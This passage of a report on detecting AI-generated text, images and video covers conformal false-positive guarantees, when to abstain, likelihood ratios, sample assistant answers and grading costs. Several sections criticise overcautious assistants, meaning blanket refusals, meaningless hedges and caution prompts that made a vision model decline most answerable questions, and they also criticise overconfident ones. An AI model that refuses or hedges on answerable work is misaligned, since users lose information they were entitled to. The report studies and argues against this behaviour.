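Software should also give no verdict when it has failed to analyse an item. Singh and colleagues describe a common programming shortcut in which an image detector that can't open a file returns a score of 0, which the rest of the system treats as strong evidence that the image is real. Their own system made the opposite mistake, treating missing scores as strong evidence of AI.

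### What conformal methods guarantee

Chow's rule needs a trustworthy probability, which few detectors provide. *Conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods, needs only a score and a set of authentic examples. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply it to detecting AI text.

Suppose an instructor has 999 old essays and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. The instructor runs the detector on all of them and on a new essay, and calculates:

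p-value = (1 + number of old essays scoring at least as high as the new one) / 1,000

The instructor flags the new essay if this value is 1% or less, which means that at most nine old essays score as high. If a student wrote the new essay and it resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Whether the detector is good or bad, the essay then has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged.

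It also requires no AI-generated examples, so the guarantee still holds when a new chatbot appears. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies the method to chest X-rays. It uses 3,000 genuine images to set a detector's false-alarm rate at 5%, then tests the detector on an image generator left out of its training. Content from a new generator can still escape detection, because the guarantee covers only authentic items.

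A p-value of 1% means that a result at least this extreme would occur 1% of the time if a student had written the essay. Reading it as a 1% chance that a student wrote the essay transposes the conditional. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a website where users choose the type of text and the false-positive rate, which defaults to 5%. Even if that rate is guaranteed, most flags will be wrong when AI-generated texts are rare.

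A threshold that suits long texts can be quite wrong for short ones, so Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. On one benchmark, with false positives capped at 0.5%, this let Binoculars, an open-source detector, catch 73% of AI texts, up from 24%.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested very short passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews against text from two small open models. They aimed for a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives their results for Binoculars, with length in tokens (words or parts of words).

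| Length | Human texts flagged, one threshold set at 200 tokens | Human texts flagged, separate thresholds | AI texts caught, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens | 19.1% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds fixed the false-positive rate, but at 10 tokens the detector caught hardly any AI text. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for declining to give a verdict. If the detector is unlikely to catch a chosen share of AI texts at some length, every text of that length gets the answer "insufficient evidence at this length." Because this decision ignores the individual text's score, the guarantee still holds for texts that get a verdict. Among three detectors tested at six lengths, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified when the detector had to catch at least half of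 AI texts, and no combination qualified at 80%. The best tools of late 2026 catch far more, though mostly on longer texts, so the method is more useful here than the percentages.

The 5.0% figures are averages over different calibration sets and over different kinds of text. Janga and Zhan repeated the procedure 300 times with different calibration texts, and the actual rate for Binoculars usually fell between about 3% and 7%. The guarantee also covers only the overall mix of texts. At 50 tokens, another of their detectors wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages under the same threshold. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that such guarantees may not hold for subgroups or after the data change. A university could therefore average 5% overall while wrongly flagging 13% of essays by students working in a second language. To promise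 those students 5%, it would have to calibrate on their essays separately.

An institution could limit misses by calibrating the same method on AI-generated texts, but that guarantee would hold only until students switched to a new chatbot.

Conformal methods don't determine what should happen to the items a tool declines to judge, and a newsroom may have time to examine only a tenth of its videos. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated groups of 3 to 50 detectors and compared two ways of choosing which items people should check. Choosing the items the detectors disagreed on most caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than choosing the items whose average probability was closest to 50%. The study used no real detectors, and *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*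 (2026) notes that few deepfake studies have tested whether a detector's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. A newsroom should therefore check its own records before trusting either method.

### When to give a probability, or only the strength of the evidence

People who ask about the same item can need different decisions. If a video has a 30% chance of being fake, a picture editor might hold it back, a viewer might watch it and move on, and somebody about to pay the person in it should phone to check first. A single verdict from an assistant would suit at most some of them, whereas a probability lets each consider how much harm a wrong decision would do in their own case.

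Giving a probability works only if it is calibrated and the user knows what prevalence it assumes. "There is a 95% chance that this is AI-generated" leaves out the prevalence. With a likelihood ratio of 19, it would be better to say, "If half of the pictures like this are AI-generated, the chance is 95%. If one in ten is, the chance is 68%." A user who knows more about the source than the assistant does can then choose between them. An assistant with no measured error rates for similar items shouldn't give a percentage.

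Forensic scientists often leave the prior out. An expert might report that the findings are 19 times as probable if the defendant left the mark as they are if somebody else did, and the court combines this likelihood ratio with the other evidence. This division of labour suits an assistant, which usually doesn't know how many students in a class use AI. The ratio still depends on how the students write without AI, so a tidy essay is stronger evidence of AI in a class of careless writers than in a class of careful ones.

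Many people misread evidence presented as likelihood ratios. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert stated a likelihood ratio in words or numbers. Participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires. When the evidence weakly supported guilt, they tended to become less sure of it, especially if the expert had used words. A reader might similarly take "slight support for AI generation" as a hint that a photo is real. Others could overread a number, taking "19 times as probable if AI made it" to mean a 95% chance that AI made it. Giving the ratio with the resulting probability at two plausible prevalences of AI-generated photos leaves less room for either error.

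Verbal grades alone are no safer. In January 2023 OpenAI released a text classifier with five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, with "unclear" in the middle (Fortune, 2023). In OpenAI's own tests, it labelled 26% of AI texts "likely" AI-written and wrongly labelled 9% of human texts as AI-written, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. That gives the label a likelihood ratio of about 3. If one text in ten were AI-generated, a text labelled "likely" AI-written would have only a 24% chance of being so.

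### Should an assistant always decline?

OpenAI's published advice comes close to recommending no verdict. Its guidance for educators answers "not in our experience" to the question of whether AI detectors work, and explains that teachers could make judgements with lasting consequences for students. OpenAI's help page *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* tells users that ChatGPT has no knowledge of what is AI-generated, and that its answers to such questions "are random and have no basis in fact".

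Google has taken a narrower position. In January 2026, a Gemini spokesman told Chomnalez and Marchl that the company had announced verification only for content made with Google's own AI. Its portal now also detects some other companies' marks, but this doesn't help someone whose picture has no marks.

For text, OpenAI's statement is out of date. In the late-2026 tests by Desai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right about nearly all the fully human and fully AI-generated documents, which random answers could not achieve. ChatGPT still has no record of every text it has produced for other people, as the help page says, but it can judge the writing, and an instructor can use that judgement as evidence.

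These results don't justify a verdict on everything, though. The documents averaged about 750 words, and the models received a long, structured prompt. Somebody who pastes three sentences into a free chatbot may get a weaker model's guess about a text that is too short to judge. On news published after the models' release, the frontier assistants flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram's detector labelled human. If all of those flags were errors, a flag's likelihood ratio would be roughly 190 at the 0.5% rate and 19 at the 5% rate. For most photos and videos, the available tests give an assistant little reason to call an item authentic based on how it looks.

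A blanket refusal also has drawbacks. A suspicious teacher who gets no answer can try a free detector, perhaps several, until one flags the essay. A wrongly accused student may also want a second opinion, as Orion Newby's parents did. It is better for an assistant to answer only when somebody has measured its errors on similar material. It should never conclude from the text alone that a student cheated, because the text doesn't show who used the AI or what the course allowed.

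Hedging on everything gives users no more information than refusing every request for a verdict. If an assistant replies to every photo that it could be AI-generated and that users should verify it, the reply is equally probable for real and fake photos, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Users will soon learn to skip the warning, including when they need it.

Telling a model to be careful can easily produce this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested prompts meant to stop a small vision model from answering questions that its image could not support. With one prompt, the model still answered 7% of those questions but declined 38% of the questions it should have answered. With another, it answered only 0.8% of the unsupported questions but declined 71% of the ones it should have answered. A developer who adds a line about caution to an assistant's instructions should expect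 a similar trade-off, although the paper did not test AI detection.

By default, assistants have tended to be overconfident. Kim and colleagues found that none of their 19 models expressed uncertainty or intuition when explaining their judgements of portraits, whereas 49% of the human participants said they had relied on feeling or intuition.

A vague hedge can also do harm. If an assistant says it "can't rule out AI" about a genuine photo of graves, anyone who wants to deny the deaths can quote it. The assistant could instead say, "I have found no evidence that this photo is fake, and I haven't confirmed where it was taken," which is just as cautious and much harder to misuse.

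### Why "no sign of AI" does not mean "authentic"

Chomnalez and Marchl asked ChatGPT about a video made with Sora, which falsely claimed that phones in the UK now come with a digital ID installed. ChatGPT replied that the video "does not appear to be AI-generated". Most readers would take this as a verdict, despite the modest wording.

Finding nothing is weak evidence of authenticity when a tool misses many fakes. "Authentic" also means much more than the absence of AI. A photo with no AI in it may be ten years old, come from another country, or show a staged scene. Bernardino and Aparicio likewise say that a detector's score for a video is no evidence about whether the accompanying claim is true.

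An assistant should say which check it ran and what that check can miss, so that the user is left with the right amount of doubt. For example, it could say, "I found no watermark from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao, but many AI tools add no mark that I can read." It should call content "authentic" only when it has positive evidence of origin, such as the photographer's original files together with independent footage of the same place, and it should specify what that evidence confirms.

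### Answers for a teacher, a relative and a reader of war news

The right warning depends on which mistake would do more harm. Jia and colleagues call the general principle decision proportionality, and note that a detector score may be enough to queue an item for review but far too weak to justify a public accusation.

A teacher who asks about an essay could do most harm by accusing an honest student. Suppose the assistant catches 97% of AI essays and, in tests on similar homework, wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. A good answer would be:

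> This essay reads like AI writing to me, mainly because every paragraph makes its point in the same order and the examples are vague. In tests on similar homework, I mistook 1 in 200 student-written essays for AI writing. If 1 in 100 of your students' essays is AI-generated, there is about a 66% chance that this one is. If 1 in 20 is, the chance is about 91%. This isn't enough to justify accusing the student or lowering the grade, since they may have written every word. You could ask for drafts or the editing history, and discuss the essay's argument with the student.

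If nobody has run such tests, the assistant should leave out the percentages, say it doesn't know how often it is wrong about essays like this one, and give the teacher the same advice.

If someone receives a video of a nephew asking for money, false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. The assistant should put the warning first, because a frightened person may stop reading.

> Don't send any money yet. I can't tell whether this is really your nephew. I found no AI watermark, but many fakes don't have one, and fraudsters can copy both a face and a voice. Call him on a number you already had, not one from the message. If he doesn't answer, call somebody who would know where he is. If you have already paid, contact your bank now.

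A more accurate tool would hardly change this advice. Suppose one in five such videos is fake, and the tool misses a fifth of the fakes but clears every real video. After a clean result, there is still about a 5% chance that the video is fake. If losing the money would be 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, a call is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 2%. The assistant should be equally careful about answering "fake", because the aunt might then ignore her nephew even if he really is in trouble, and a phone call protects against that mistake too.

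A reader of war news can do harm by spreading a fake or by dismissing real deaths, so the warning has to cover both.

> I can't yet say whether this photo is real. One detector flagged it, but detectors often make mistakes on compressed photos like this. I found no older copy, as you would expect with any new picture. I wouldn't share it as proof of the attack, but I wouldn't call it fake either, because it may show people who really died. It would help to know whether a news agency has reached the photographer or matched the place with satellite images.

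Once somebody has done that work, the assistant should stop hedging. If independent investigators have located the graves and found other pictures of them, the assistant should say the photo is real and link to the evidence, whatever the detector returned.

### Grading an assistant's answers

A fair test includes both AI-generated and authentic items, with prompts like those users write. Graders sort each answer into "AI", "authentic" or no verdict, according to what an ordinary reader would take from it. Chomnalez and Marchl counted declined answers as failures. This is defensible when testing whether chatbots recognise fakes, but it scores an honest "I can't tell" the same as "this is real".

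Graders can instead give each outcome its own cost. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, use a formula for the total cost that also allows for gains from correct answers. Without those gains, it becomes:

expected cost per item = prevalence × (share of AI items called authentic × M + share of AI items declined × D) + (1 − prevalence) × (share of authentic items called AI × A + share of authentic items declined × D)

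The table applies it to 10,000 essays. The penalty is 10 for a false accusation, 1 for a miss and 0.5 for declining to give a verdict. In its underlying judgement, the assistant correctly identifies 97% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones.

| Prevalence | Declines every time | Says "authentic" every time | Always gives its verdict | Follows the abstention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
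| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 498 | 76 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 490 | 281 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 480 | 480 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |

Testing only at 50% prevalence would show no difference between always giving a verdict and following the abstention rule. At 1%, an assistant that always gave its verdict would do more harm than one that called every essay authentic. Always declining is burdensome here because the teacher would have to follow up all 10,000 essays. At 50% prevalence, always declining would beat the assistant's plain verdicts only if the harm assigned to declining were below 0.04.

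People may disagree about the costs, so graders should also publish the errors themselves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses two measures for systems that can decline. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the items the system answers, which is its error rate on those items if every error counts as 1. *Coverage* is the share of items it answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that neither accuracy on the answered items nor coverage is enough alone, because an assistant can achieve high accuracy by answering only the easy questions.

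Even reporting both the share declined and the error rate on the rest can mislead when AI-generated items are rare. At 1% prevalence, the assistant that follows the abstention rule declines to judge only 1.5% of the essays and is wrong about 0.03% of the rest. But the essays it declines include every AI essay it detected, so it never correctly calls anything AI. Guan and colleagues saw a milder version of this in data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. A method that capped only the total share declined, at 30%, declined 73% of the rarer class and 27% of the more common one. Graders should therefore report the share declined separately for AI-generated and authentic items.

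Answers that contain a probability need to be tested for calibration at more than one prevalence. The *Brier score* combines calibration with the ability to tell items apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.070 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.073, compared with 0.098 for the best model of a month earlier. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.437, much worse than always answering 50%.

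A low Brier score can also come from prevalence alone. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, an assistant that answers "1%" about every essay is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.01, but it doesn't help an instructor tell which essays are AI-generated. Graders should compare each assistant's score with the score of that constant answer, and check that the assistant gives higher probabilities to AI-generated items than to authentic ones.
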